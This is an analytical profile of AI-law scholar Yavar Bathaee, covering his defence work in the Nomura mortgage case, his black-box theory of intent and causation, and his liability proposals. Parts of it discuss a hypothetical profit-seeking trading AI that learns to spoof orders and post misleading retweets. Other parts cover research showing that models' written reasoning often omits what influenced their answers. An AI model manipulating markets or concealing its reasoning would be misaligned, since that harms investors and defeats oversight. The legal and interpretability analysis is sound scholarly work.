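# Yavar Bathaee, litigator and writer on AI law

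## Computer science, law school and defence work at Sullivan & Cromwell

Yavar Bathaee is an American litigator who writes about how courts should assign liability when artificial intelligence causes harm. He studied computer science before he became a lawyer. In his best-known work, *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, he argued that legal tests based on human intentions and foreseeable results fail when nobody can tell how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions. He wrote that he knew of no earlier detailed attempt to work through those problems, which is much of the reason people still read him. He now practises at his own firm, Bathaee Dunne, which represents plaintiffs. Law360's list of his court cases, *Yavar Bathaee*, has 62 entries, the latest from May 2026.

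A commercial litigator handles business disputes in court, such as those over broken contracts, price-fixing or misleading statements to investors. Most of the work happens on paper, long before any trial. The plaintiff starts by filing a complaint, which describes what the defendant allegedly did and which laws it broke. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case on the complaint alone. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. If the case continues, each side has to hand over relevant emails and records, and lawyers question witnesses under oath. This stage, called discovery, can take years and cost millions, so a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss has a strong reason to settle.

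Large defence firms like Sullivan & Cromwell, in New York, mostly bill corporate clients by the hour, while plaintiffs' firms more often work for a share of whatever they recover. A plaintiff has to prove every element of a claim, so a defendant can win by defeating just one. In fraud cases, defence lawyers often challenge scienter, the guilty state of mind (an intent to deceive, or recklessness) that the law requires. Plaintiffs usually have to prove it with circumstantial evidence, because nobody can observe a state of mind directly.

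In the author note to his 2018 article, Bathaee listed a B.S. in Computer Science and Engineering from the University of California, Davis, and a J.D. from Fordham University School of Law. He gave no dates and mentioned no work as a programmer. He described himself as an associate at Sullivan & Cromwell. A court filing shows he was there by February 2015, so he spent at least three years at the firm.

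### The Nomura case

That filing comes from a lawsuit over the mortgage securities that helped bring on the 2008 financial crisis. To make such a security, a bank pools thousands of home loans in a trust and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are two companies with a mandate from Congress to support the mortgage market. Between 2005 and 2007 they bought about $2 billion of these securities from seven deals that the American arm of Nomura, a Japanese bank, had arranged. House prices then collapsed, and in September 2008 a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took control of both companies.

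Judge Denise Cote (2015) recounted in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc* that the agency brought sixteen lawsuits against banks in September 2011. Fact discovery alone ran until December 2013, and only the Nomura case reached trial. American Banker's *Nomura, RBS Slammed by Judge for 'Enormous' Mortgage Deception* put the agency's settlements with other banks at $17.9 billion. Nomura's co-defendant, RBS Securities, had underwritten four of the seven deals at issue.

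Bathaee is one of eight Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers on the cover of Nomura's *Defendants' Pretrial Memorandum of Law* (2015), which laid out the banks' case. The lists of counsel printed with Cote's opinion and with Judge Wesley's opinion on appeal omit him. The cover shows that he worked on the defence, but nothing shows which of its arguments he drafted, so they are best read as the client's.

The agency alleged that the documents Nomura gave investors contained false statements about whether lenders had followed their own lending rules, how large the loans were compared with the value of the houses, whether the borrowers lived in those houses, and how the securities had earned their credit ratings. It sued mainly under Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933. A buyer suing under that section does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so scienter should have been irrelevant,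 but it became an issue because of the house appraisals.

Nomura argued that an appraisal is a professional's opinion. Under a 2011 appeals court decision, *Fait v. Regions Financial*, an opinion could create liability only if it was objectively false and the person who gave it did not believe it. Cote had already held that the belief that mattered was the appraiser's, not the bank's. The agency therefore had to prove what hundreds of appraisers had thought about houses they had valued up to a decade earlier. It planned to call none of them, while Nomura had four who would appear voluntarily and swear that they had believed their figures and still did.

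Nomura pointed out that it had told investors that lenders "generally" followed their lending guidelines and that there were exceptions, sometimes a substantial number. It also argued that the alleged errors would not have changed a reasonable investor's mind, because the buyers were large institutions that considered many other factors, including their expectations for house prices.

Finally, Nomura argued that falling house prices, and not anything in its documents, had caused the losses. Prices fell by about 33% between April 2007 and May 2009. When Freddie Mac's own shareholders sued it, Freddie Mac had told a court that its losses came from "an industry-wide collapse", a statement Nomura could now use against the other side. Nomura also relied on a study by the real estate economist Kerry Vandell, who found that the alleged defects had no effect on how the loans performed. Ten days before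 Nomura filed its memorandum, Cote had excluded a statistical analysis by Vandell as flawed, though she let him testify at trial.

### A computer program as evidence

The dispute over appraisals was largely about an automated valuation model, a computer program that estimates property values. Appraisals mattered because they affect a loan's loan-to-value ratio. An $80,000 loan on a house appraised at $100,000 has a ratio of 80%, and investors at the time understood that risk rises substantially above that level. If the house is really worth $90,000, the ratio is 89%, so the inflated appraisal makes the loan look safer than it is.

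The agency could not re-examine nearly 16,000 loans, so its statistician drew a sample of 796. Its appraisal expert, John Kilpatrick, had enough information to value 672 of the houses. According to Cote, Kilpatrick's program took between 100 and 2,000 nearby sales from the year before each house's appraisal. It then ran a regression to estimate how much each of up to six features contributed to the price, including floor area, lot size, number of bathrooms and the value assigned by the local tax office. The program applied the results to the house to estimate its market value at the time.

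The original appraisals came out 8.92% too high on average. Kilpatrick flagged 208 of them, 31% of the total, as inflated by at least 15.1%.

Among other criticisms, Nomura's defence said that the program's estimates missed actual sale prices by 17% on average, and by more than 10% over half the time. Kilpatrick countered that, once he set aside the most extreme 5% at each end, the estimates came within 1.26% of sale prices on average. Both figures could be right, because a program can be unbiased across hundreds of houses and still be inaccurate for individual ones. The two sides probably used different kinds of average, one in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out and one in which they add up.

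Nomura also objected that the tax values dated from 2010 to 2014, after the crash, but the regression reduced this problem by matching them to sale prices from the time of the appraisal. Its more serious complaint was that Kilpatrick had thrown out 22% of the comparable sales because they fitted his model badly. Nomura calculated that restoring them would have raised his estimates by about 18% and eliminated the average inflation. Cote accepted Kilpatrick's explanation that this was a routine way to remove outliers. She also had better evidence than his word, because four commercial programs he had not built found average inflation of more than 10%, which is higher than his own figure.

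The defence also argued that Kilpatrick's test for inflated appraisals was too loose. It used a 68% confidence interval, where statisticians normally use 95%. Nomura said that random error alone would therefore make 16% of the sample look inflated. Sixteen per cent of 672 is about 108, or roughly half of the 208 appraisals that Kilpatrick flagged.

Cote declined to work through this. She reasoned that the program only had to pick out appraisals for closer review, and that Jerry Hausman, the MIT economist who raised the statistical objections, had never built such a model or compared Kilpatrick's with any other. This is not a complete answer, because she also used the program's estimates to recalculate loan-to-value ratios. The commercial programs' results are again a better answer. They included values for 181 of the 208 flagged houses, and 180 of those values were below the original appraisal.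 If half the flags had been flukes, the commercial programs would probably have disagreed with more of them, although such programs draw on similar public records and may share some errors.

This evidence concerned whether the appraisals were wrong. To show that the appraisers had not believed them, the agency relied on a second tool, a list of 31 questions that Kilpatrick had drawn up from professional appraisal standards. The questions were mostly dry and factual; the first was whether the address and parcel number were enough to identify the property. Each "no" added points, and a score of 20 marked the appraisal as not credible. Of the 205 flagged appraisals that Kilpatrick could score, 184 failed.

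Nomura replied that he had made up the weights and had never tested whether the scores could distinguish good appraisals from bad ones. Some of the requirements, such as a rule that land should make up between 20% and 30% of a property's value, appeared in no professional standard. The defence also applied its argument from chance to the questionnaire. If about half of the flagged appraisals were not inflated, a sound test of credibility should have cleared many of them, but this one failed nine in ten. Most importantly, a score does not measure what a person believed.

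Cote had partly agreed on that last point. In January 2015 she barred Kilpatrick from giving an opinion on the appraisers' beliefs, but she was free to draw the inference herself, and she did. In her view, an appraisal that was badly inflated and also broke the profession's basic rules was strong circumstantial evidence that the appraiser had not believed it. She found support elsewhere in the record, including evidence that appraisers had used the sale price of a house as a target. A regression and a questionnaire helped her reach a finding about the state of mind of 184 appraisers, most of whom the court never heard from.

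Cote asked Kilpatrick why he had not bought a commercial program. He answered that he knew he would have to explain his method under oath, and that he could not have done so with the commercial products, which the opinion calls "black box" models. Three years later Bathaee used the same phrase in the title of his article, but it was already common, and there is no sign that he took it from this case.

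### Judgment and appeal

Cote decided the case without a jury. The agency had dropped a claim under another section of the Act in January 2015, and she had ruled that Section 12(a)(2) gives no right to a jury trial. Before the trial, she had also ruled out the defences that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac knew the statements were false and that the banks had taken reasonable care. The trial ran from 16 March to 9 April 2015. Witnesses under the parties' control gave their main testimony in writing and came to court for cross-examination, which went badly for some of the defence experts. One had compared Kilpatrick's program with its commercial rivals and ranked it worst on six of eight measures. Cross-examination showed that his data contained a miscoded sale, which the other side had pointed out to him more than three months earlier. He had also left out median error, a measure he had used before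 and on which Kilpatrick's program did best.

On 11 May Cote ruled for the agency in a 361-page opinion. She wrote that the magnitude of falsity, "conservatively measured, is enormous". She found that about 13% of the loans were larger than the value of the house securing them, though Nomura had told investors that none were. She noted that the defendants had attacked the agency's evidence rather than trying to prove their statements true. She also rejected their argument that the housing crash had caused the losses.

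emptywheel's *Lessons From The FCIC Final Report In FHFA v. Nomura* gives the judgment as $806 million. The real cost to the banks was lower, because the agency had to hand back the securities in return. When the ruling came out, before Cote had set a figure, Fortune's *Nomura misled Fannie, Freddie on mortgage bonds, U.S. judge finds* (2015) carried an estimate that the agency might recover around $450 million.

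Nomura and RBS appealed, but a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit upheld the judgment in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc.* (2017), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

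## The 2018 article on why opaque AI defeats tests of intent and causation

Bathaee's 2018 article concerns programs that learn from data, and he used university admissions to explain how they differ from programs that follow fixed rules. One program multiplies an applicant's SAT score by 10 and grade average by 6, adjusts for the difficulty of the high school, and admits the top 10%. Anyone who reads this formula can see why it rejected someone. A second program receives the same scores along with years of past admissions decisions and learns its own rule from them, so there is no written rule to look up.

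### Complexity and dimensionality

Deep neural networks are hard to understand because of what Bathaee called complexity. A network consists of layers of artificial neurons, each of which adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. Training adjusts these weights until the network's answers fit the training examples. Bathaee held that no single neuron encodes a distinct part of the decision, because thousands of them produce it together. A cluster of neurons may detect something recognisable, such as an eye in a photograph, but often it detects patterns that mean nothing to people. He compared what a network learns to riding a bicycle, which people learn by practice and cannot teach by describing it.

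He called the other source of opacity dimensionality, and illustrated it with the support vector machine, a simpler kind of program. To guess from height and weight whether a person is male or female, the program treats each person as a point on a graph and looks for the line that separates the two groups with the widest gap on either side, since that line will probably sort new people best. With three variables the line becomes a plane. With 17 variables, or 1,000, it becomes a surface, possibly curved, that nobody can picture.

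This second argument is weaker. Nobody can picture 1,000 dimensions, but if the surface is flat, the program amounts to a list of 1,000 weights, and an expert can see which are largest. The program becomes hard to interpret only when the surface is curved, because the effect of one variable then depends on the values of the others.

Bathaee defined the Black Box Problem as the inability to fully understand how an AI makes its decisions or to predict them. He distinguished two degrees of it. With a strong black box, nobody can work out, even afterwards, how the system reached a decision, which information settled the outcome, or how the inputs rank in importance. A weak black box is also opaque, but an expert can probe it to get a rough ranking of the inputs. He described both as idealisations and expected real systems to have some of these limits and not others.

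### Intent

A machine has no intentions, so Bathaee thought a court could only ask what its designer or user intended. Ordinary code often helps to answer that, because someone who writes instructions for breaking into computers presumably intends to break into them. But a program that has learned its own methods contains no such instructions.

He sorted the law's intent tests into three classes. Effect intent tests concern whether a person meant to bring about the unlawful result. Basis intent tests concern a person's reasons for an act or opinion. Gatekeeping intent tests determine whether a claim can go ahead.

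Effect intent had already been hard to prove in high-frequency trading, where programs with fixed rules buy and sell within fractions of a second. Judges threw out early lawsuits over these programs because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had meant to distort prices. Prosecutors did succeed in *United States v. Coscia*, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Michael Coscia had used programs for spoofing, which means placing orders with the aim of cancelling them once they have moved the price. The programs cancelled his large orders after a set number of milliseconds, when another trader began to fill them, or once his small orders had gone through. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Bathaee warned that most cases would have no such witness.

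In his main hypothetical, a designer builds a system of neural networks to trade shares, with the sole instruction to make a profit. The system has access to share prices, business news and a Twitter account. Within months it is making money, though nobody knows how. It places orders and rapidly withdraws some of them, and it has learned to retweet news articles before and after its trades. Then the price of a share it often trades collapses within seconds, and the system profits. Investors sue for fraud, alleging that the withdrawn orders manipulated the market and that some of the retweets were false.

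The investors have to prove scienter, and the designer answers that he asked only for profit and never intended any of this. If the system is a weak black box, an expert might identify the kind of tweet it responded to, but not its overall strategy. Bathaee concluded that a test of whether the creator intended the effect would almost never lead to liability. Failing to restrain the system might be negligent, but negligence is not enough for fraud.

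He was probably right about tests that require a purpose, such as the one for manipulating commodity prices. But this example involves Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal ban on securities fraud, under which courts generally accept recklessness. In Bathaee's account, the designer seems to have noticed the retweets and withdrawn orders before the crash and left the system running because it was profitable, which a plaintiff would call reckless.

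*Coscia* was also decided partly on evidence that did not depend on Park. In a footnote, Bathaee mentioned that Coscia's order-to-fill ratio, which compares the orders a trader places with those that go through, was 1,600%, against 91% for other traders. A self-taught program would leave the same kind of record. Bathaee pointed out that if a program spoofed only 10% of the time, the spoofing could go unnoticed among hundreds of thousands of honest trades, but the same is true of a program with fixed rules.

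He illustrated basis intent with computer-generated home appraisals and antitrust law. A monopolist may normally refuse to do business with a competitor if it has a legitimate business reason. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains would not sell lift tickets to the owner of a fourth, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger owner because the refusal made sense only as a way to hurt the competitor.

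Bathaee imagined a dominant software company that uses AI to remove poorly performing features from its product, including one that a competitor depends on. The AI may have removed that feature because it was slow, or because it had profit figures and calculated that hurting the competitor was most profitable. Managers may also have deployed the AI because they expected that result. Bathaee argued that examining the AI could not show which explanation was true. Ordinary evidence might, such as emails in which managers discussed the competitor, since these are readable even if the AI is opaque.

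His example of gatekeeping intent is a judge who sentences criminals with the help of an AI trained on past sentences. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral law that burdens one race more than others is constitutional unless someone proves discriminatory intent. If past judges were biased and zip codes correlate with race, the AI may learn to weigh zip codes heavily, even though neither the AI nor the judge who follows it intends to discriminate. Ranking the AI's inputs by importance helps little, because a factor such as employment may decide one case and make no difference in the next.

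The example is realistic, but its outcome depends little on opacity. Even a fully transparent program that gave weight to zip codes would probably pass the *Davis* test, as long as nobody had chosen them to disadvantage a race. Bathaee acknowledged that courts already dismiss many such claims against human officials.

### Causation

Bathaee divided causation tests into two kinds. One kind, conduct-regulating causation, limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Proximate cause is the main example. These tests are meant to make people take precautions against risks they can foresee. He argued that if even the creator of an AI cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either, so the limit becomes arbitrary.

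This demands more foresight than the law does. According to a treatise Bathaee quoted in a footnote, a defendant need only foresee the *kind* of harm that occurred. The designer of the trading system could have predicted that a program with a Twitter account and no goal except profit might mislead someone, even though he could not have predicted its strategy.

Conduct-nexus causation requires some minimum link between the unlawful conduct and the injury. One form of it is reliance, the rule that a victim of fraud must have acted on the false statement. In Bathaee's example, the victim is a large investor that lets an AI program choose its investments, and the program picks a company that has lied about a research project. The investor can show that the program received data affected by the lie, but the program may have given that data no weight. If the company instead had to disprove reliance,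 it would face the same problem. Bathaee saw one solution: the investor could keep a snapshot of the AI from the day of the decision. An expert could then change the inputs and see whether the decision changed, but he thought this would work only for a weak black box.

The other form is standing, the constitutional rule that a plaintiff in federal court must have an injury "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct. He imagined a federal agency that uses an AI to allocate oil drilling rights, and a neighbouring landowner whose property is damaged. The landowner would have to show the connection at the start of the case, before any expert had examined the AI. This looks like his least convincing example, because a court can trace the damage to drilling the agency allowed without knowing why the AI chose the site.

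### Objections from other lawyers

*Beyond the Iudex Threshold* (2024) shares Bathaee's diagnosis, and the heading of one part claims that intent and causation do not work for machine judgments. Other scholars think this view overstates the machines' independence. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, pointed out that most existing AI was not autonomous and only helped people such as doctors and financial advisers make decisions. That description of the technology is now dated, because companies sell agents that send email and make purchases on their own.

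Tschider's objection, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, depends less on the state of the technology. She argues that human choices lie behind whatever an AI system does, because people select the data, design the system, and train, test and tune it. But people's choices can contribute to a harm that nobody intended or foresaw, and Tschider also finds that the law offers very few remedies when AI products are unsafe. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, takes a position in between, attributing some harms to human design, such as flawed code, and others to the AI's individual judgment, which people influenced but did not design. Bathaee's argument is strongest for the second kind of harm.

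In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never simply described what was in someone's mind. Courts infer or impute it, and sometimes treat it as a fiction, to assign blame and manage risk. Judge Cote's finding about the appraisers in the Nomura case is an example.

Part of the answer in Bathaee's article is that courts infer intent with rules of thumb about people, for example that someone who intimidates a witness probably feels guilty. Nobody has comparable rules for a neural network. As a substitute, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes scoring, from an agent's behaviour, how strongly it seems to have aimed at a particular result. If the score is inconclusive, the method generates variations on the situation and scores those too. Even a clear score would describe only the machine's aim, though, and a court would still need a reason to attribute that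 aim to the machine's owner. Gervais and Nay's point about imputed intent suggests that judges could supply one.

These scholars present their arguments as general claims about AI law, not as replies to Bathaee. *Legal dispositionism and artificially intelligent attributions* does cite him, in a footnote pointing to his article for further examples.

### What neurons can show

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that no single neuron encodes a distinct part of a decision, a claim that had seemed safe for years. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had earlier started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting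 a neuron's positive and negative signals separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

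So Bathaee seems to have been wrong that the parts are mostly unreadable, but right that many of them work together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, a word or piece of a word. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so an expert witness would have a lot to explain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

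A court would also want to know whether a piece of information caused a decision, and a list of active concepts does not show that. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict how changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The investigator did no better than one that had read only the conversation. One of the tools describes internal activity in ordinary language. Its descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant information and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where that was true. None of the three tools reads neurons directly, so neuron-based methods may do better. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such methods have helped an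 auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

### Whether an AI can give its reasons

Bathaee also assumed that a black-box AI could not communicate its reasons. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lawyer might want to read it like an employee's emails. To test whether this reasoning can be trusted, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that favours one of the answers. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

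In 2025 results cited by Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint's influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave 12 open models 498 questions with six types of hint, and they acknowledged the influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users did, so a company that kept only the answers would have lost much of the evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts in 10,506 such cases and finds that they diverge in 55.4%.

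Written reasoning is therefore most useful when it admits a plan, because a record that mentions none proves little. If the trading system had written that it would place fake orders to move the price, investors would have strong evidence of what it was doing. If its designer had read those words and done nothing, investors would also have evidence of scienter. But written reasoning can fail to reflect how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, although other work it reviews finds their reasoning more faithful when they need it to solve the problem.

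This evidence may also be getting worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team now does forensic work on why models misbehave, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. One of the team's methods detects concepts that a model is ready to put into words but has not. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and found that these concepts sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing, which is similar to Bathaee's bicycle example.

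### Experiments on the inputs

The most promising evidence for a court comes from the kind of experiment that Bathaee suggested for the investor's snapshot. Karvonen and colleagues automated it for language models. In one case, the model Gemma gave the output of a piece of code as the numbers from 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts, when the right answer was 2 to 11. After the investigating program renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 attempts. A full investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars.

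The method does not require anyone to understand the network, which undermines the idea of a strong black box. An expert with a working copy of a system and its original inputs can change one input and see what happens. Whether a system is a strong or a weak black box may then depend less on its design than on whether somebody kept a copy. However, some behaviour changes with trivial rewording, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the explanations their program writes are often partly wrong, even though the measured results are sound. An experiment on one decision also may not reveal a general rule, but reliance concerns one decision. To test for it, an expert could remove the false research claims from the investor's data, run the program again and see whether it still bought the shares.

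The investor owns that program, but the people suing over the trading system do not own it and normally get access only in discovery, after they have survived a motion to dismiss. Bathaee made this point about gatekeeping tests and standing, and it still holds if experiments become cheaper.

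## His proposals for liability and his work on AI-generated opinions

In the 2018 article, Bathaee illustrated basis intent with a hypothetical bank that uses AI to value the homes behind its mortgage loans. The bank includes those values in the documents it gives investors when selling securities backed by the loans. The values prove wrong, and an investor sues under Sections 11 and 12 of the Securities Act of 1933, which cover false statements in such documents. Bathaee later devoted an article to the subject, *Artificial Intelligence Opinion Liability*, in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (volume 35, issue 1, 2020).

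### The Omnicare rule

Courts treat valuations as opinions, which are harder to attack than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that someone who states an opinion makes one factual claim, which is that they hold that opinion. A sincere opinion is therefore not a false statement of fact, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The Court did allow investors to sue over opinions that mislead by omission. Its example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful." If the company had never asked a lawyer, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, the statement could mislead investors even if the managers sincerely believed it.

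Bathaee thought the bank would usually win on both points. It can say that it built a sophisticated system, checked it against past data and believed the results. The investor may reply that the system was too inaccurate to rely on, or that the bank tested it badly, but those complaints of carelessness do not show that the bank disbelieved its numbers.

As for omissions, suppose the investor alleges that the AI ignored floor area. The bank can answer that it gave the AI the floor area of every house. If the system is a weak black box, the bank may be able to add that the number of bathrooms mattered more than floor area. Bathaee argued that the investor could not prove that the AI gave floor area too little weight or was too inaccurate to rely on. He concluded that the bank would be "functionally immune" from claims about omissions.

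This goes too far, because an expert can measure a program's accuracy without knowing how it works, by comparing its values with sale prices, as both sides did in the Nomura case. Under *Omnicare*, investors can also expect an opinion to fit the information the speaker had, which would include the bank's own test results. If the tests showed large errors and the bank didn't disclose them, investors could show that it had misled them without explaining how the AI worked. Bathaee partly conceded this in a footnote, where he wrote that his conclusion assumed the bank had designed and tested the AI appropriately. His argument about timing was stronger, because investors need those test results, which the bank holds, to write a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss.

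The example closely resembles the Nomura case, including its use of Section 12 and a similar rule about sincere opinions. In a footnote to the example, he cited a 2014 ruling from that lawsuit to show that companies such as Fannie Mae had used automated valuation models to review loans. He did not say there that he had worked on the case or that it had given him the idea, so its influence is an inference, though a reasonable one.

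He also replaced the human appraisers with a program that produces the value. Judge Cote could infer what the appraisers had believed, but with no appraiser, the investor has to prove what the bank believed.

### Why he rejected transparency standards and strict liability

Bathaee doubted that regulators could set a minimum standard of transparency for AI the way environmental regulators cap a chemical at so many parts per million. Nobody knew whether the best systems could become easier to understand, and he expected larger networks to be harder to understand. A minimum standard might therefore ban better systems or encourage companies to evade it. Regulators would also be making design decisions, for example by forcing a company to use a smaller and less accurate network. He feared, too, that the cost of compliance would keep out start-ups. He compared this to banking, where a newcomer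 may need a year or more, and permission from at least two regulators, before it can open.

He thought the government might still need rules on how carefully companies design AI, what limits they place on it and how much risk they pass to other people. His objections have little force against rules about keeping evidence. A law could leave the size of the network to the bank and still require it to keep a working copy of its program and the inputs for each house, so that an expert could later run experiments on a disputed value.

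The other response is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Bathaee argued that this suits ordinary products because manufacturers know how often their products injure people and how badly, so they can redesign the products or buy insurance, but the developer of a black box may not know what to insure against. He supported this with a quotation from a 1993 appeals court decision, although the passage is about consumers buying insurance for themselves. He also expected large companies to accept the risk of ruinous damages and new ones to stay out of the market.

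Defenders of strict liability can answer that it can limit how much of a risky activity companies do, even when no one can foresee the particular harms. Suppose an AI appraisal costs the bank $300 less than a human one, but its errors cost investors an average of $500 more per house. If the bank is liable only for carelessness, and it has been careful, it pays nothing for those errors and uses the program on every house. If it is strictly liable, the program costs it $200 more per house than a human appraiser, so it will go back to human appraisers or use the program only where it makes fewer mistakes. The bank needs to know the average loss, which it can estimate from sale prices, but it doesn't have to explain individual errors. Bathaee's insurance argument is stronger for a system that is new, or that fails rarely and disastrously, because nobody knows the average yet.

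Other scholars share Bathaee's premise but reach the opposite conclusion. According to Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many of them believe that opacity will usually make it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect, which mainstream tort theory treats as a reason for strict liability. Geistfeld thinks the theory biases the analysis towards strict liability. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website that reviews recent legal scholarship, agrees with Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) that strict liability is the better standard for the near term. A committee of the British Columbia Law Institute took a position closer to Bathaee's. According to the institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, the committee denied that strict liability is the only solution and recommended adapting existing tort law.

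### The sliding scale

Bathaee proposed that the legal test should vary with how transparent the AI is and how closely people supervise it. He set this out in a table with four boxes, which in plainer words are:

| | Transparent AI | Black-box AI |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation | Using AI without understanding it counts as evidence about intent and foreseeable harm |
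| **Less supervision** | Courts relax those tests and ask whether the user was negligent | The creator or user bears the risks that come from opacity |

When a person makes the final decision with an AI's help, Bathaee would mostly keep existing law, but blind trust in an opaque system could be evidence of recklessness or wilful blindness. He quoted the Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness, which requires that a person believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it. Merely failing to understand a program does not meet that test. Bathaee gave a better example in the same footnote. A trader who sees a program constantly placing and cancelling orders may suspect spoofing, and would be wilfully blind if he then failed to monitor or limit the program. This is hard to reconcile with Bathaee's earlier trading example, in which he expected the designer to escape liability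 despite having seen much the same behaviour.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) takes a similar view of lawyers who file documents citing court cases that an AI invented. Some of these lawyers have blamed the black box when judges punished them. The paper argues that invented cases are a foreseeable engineering risk and that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents.

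For AI that acts on its own, Bathaee borrowed *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, including deliberate ones. He quoted the English jurist William Blackstone's example of a tavern servant who sells a customer bad wine. The owner never ordered that sale but had given a general command to sell wine, which is much like telling an AI to make a profit.

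Bathaee would use this rule only where failure is especially dangerous or likely to hurt outsiders, as in medical procedures and highly interconnected markets. Elsewhere he preferred the rule that makes employers liable for carelessly hiring, training or supervising someone. Letting an opaque AI act on its own might be enough to prove carelessness.

The analogy is incomplete because an AI, unlike an employee, has no intentions to attribute to its owner. To address this, Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular law. They argue that attributing the conduct in this way makes legal personhood for AI systems unnecessary.

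Bathaee acknowledged that his rule for dangerous settings would work like strict liability. This is hard to reconcile with his objection that developers cannot predict what a black box will do, since the rule would cover exactly those systems. His reason was that people who choose to use an unpredictable system should bear its risks, which is close to the argument about limiting risky activities. He still differs from supporters of strict liability over how many uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify it.

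He then adjusted the test for each kind of intent. For effect intent and gatekeeping intent, evidence of negligence would be enough when the AI is autonomous. For example, someone alleging racial discrimination by a government AI could obtain discovery by showing that officials had trained, tested or deployed it carelessly enough. For basis intent, courts would presume that the user of an autonomous black box had no sufficient justification for its decisions apart from its past accuracy, unless the user proved otherwise.

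For proximate cause, courts would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of letting an opaque AI act alone, even if nobody could have predicted that specific harm. Bathaee called this a question of "conceivability", a test that is very easy to meet because almost any harm is conceivable. His heading for this part also mentions conduct-nexus causation, but he wrote only about proximate cause, so he offered no new rule for the investor whose AI may have ignored a company's lie or for the landowner near the oil drilling.

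Judges could not make all these changes themselves, and Bathaee admitted that his scheme would need a "full-scale revision" of many laws. For instance, *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a post on a corporate law blog, traces the scienter requirement for private suits under Section 10(b) to a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which prevents trial judges from accepting negligence instead.

### The appraisal system with and without a reviewer

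Bathaee treated the appraisal system, with a bank employee reviewing every value before publication, as an example of supervised AI. He would hold the bank liable if it relied on the program unreasonably, for example by ignoring an implausible value or biased data, or by failing to test the system. Continuing to rely on a program that might be making flawed decisions could amount to recklessness. He presented this as a case that existing law can handle, but under *Omnicare* a sincere opinion is not false merely because it is unreasonable, and he had already made the test easier for investors to meet.

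The review's value as evidence depends largely on how thorough it is. If the program values a house at $100,000 and the reviewer approves the figure after seeing that similar houses sold for $90,000, the investor has good evidence of disbelief. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each house will rarely notice those lower prices. But at ten minutes each, checking values for the nearly 16,000 loans in the Nomura deals would take one person about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

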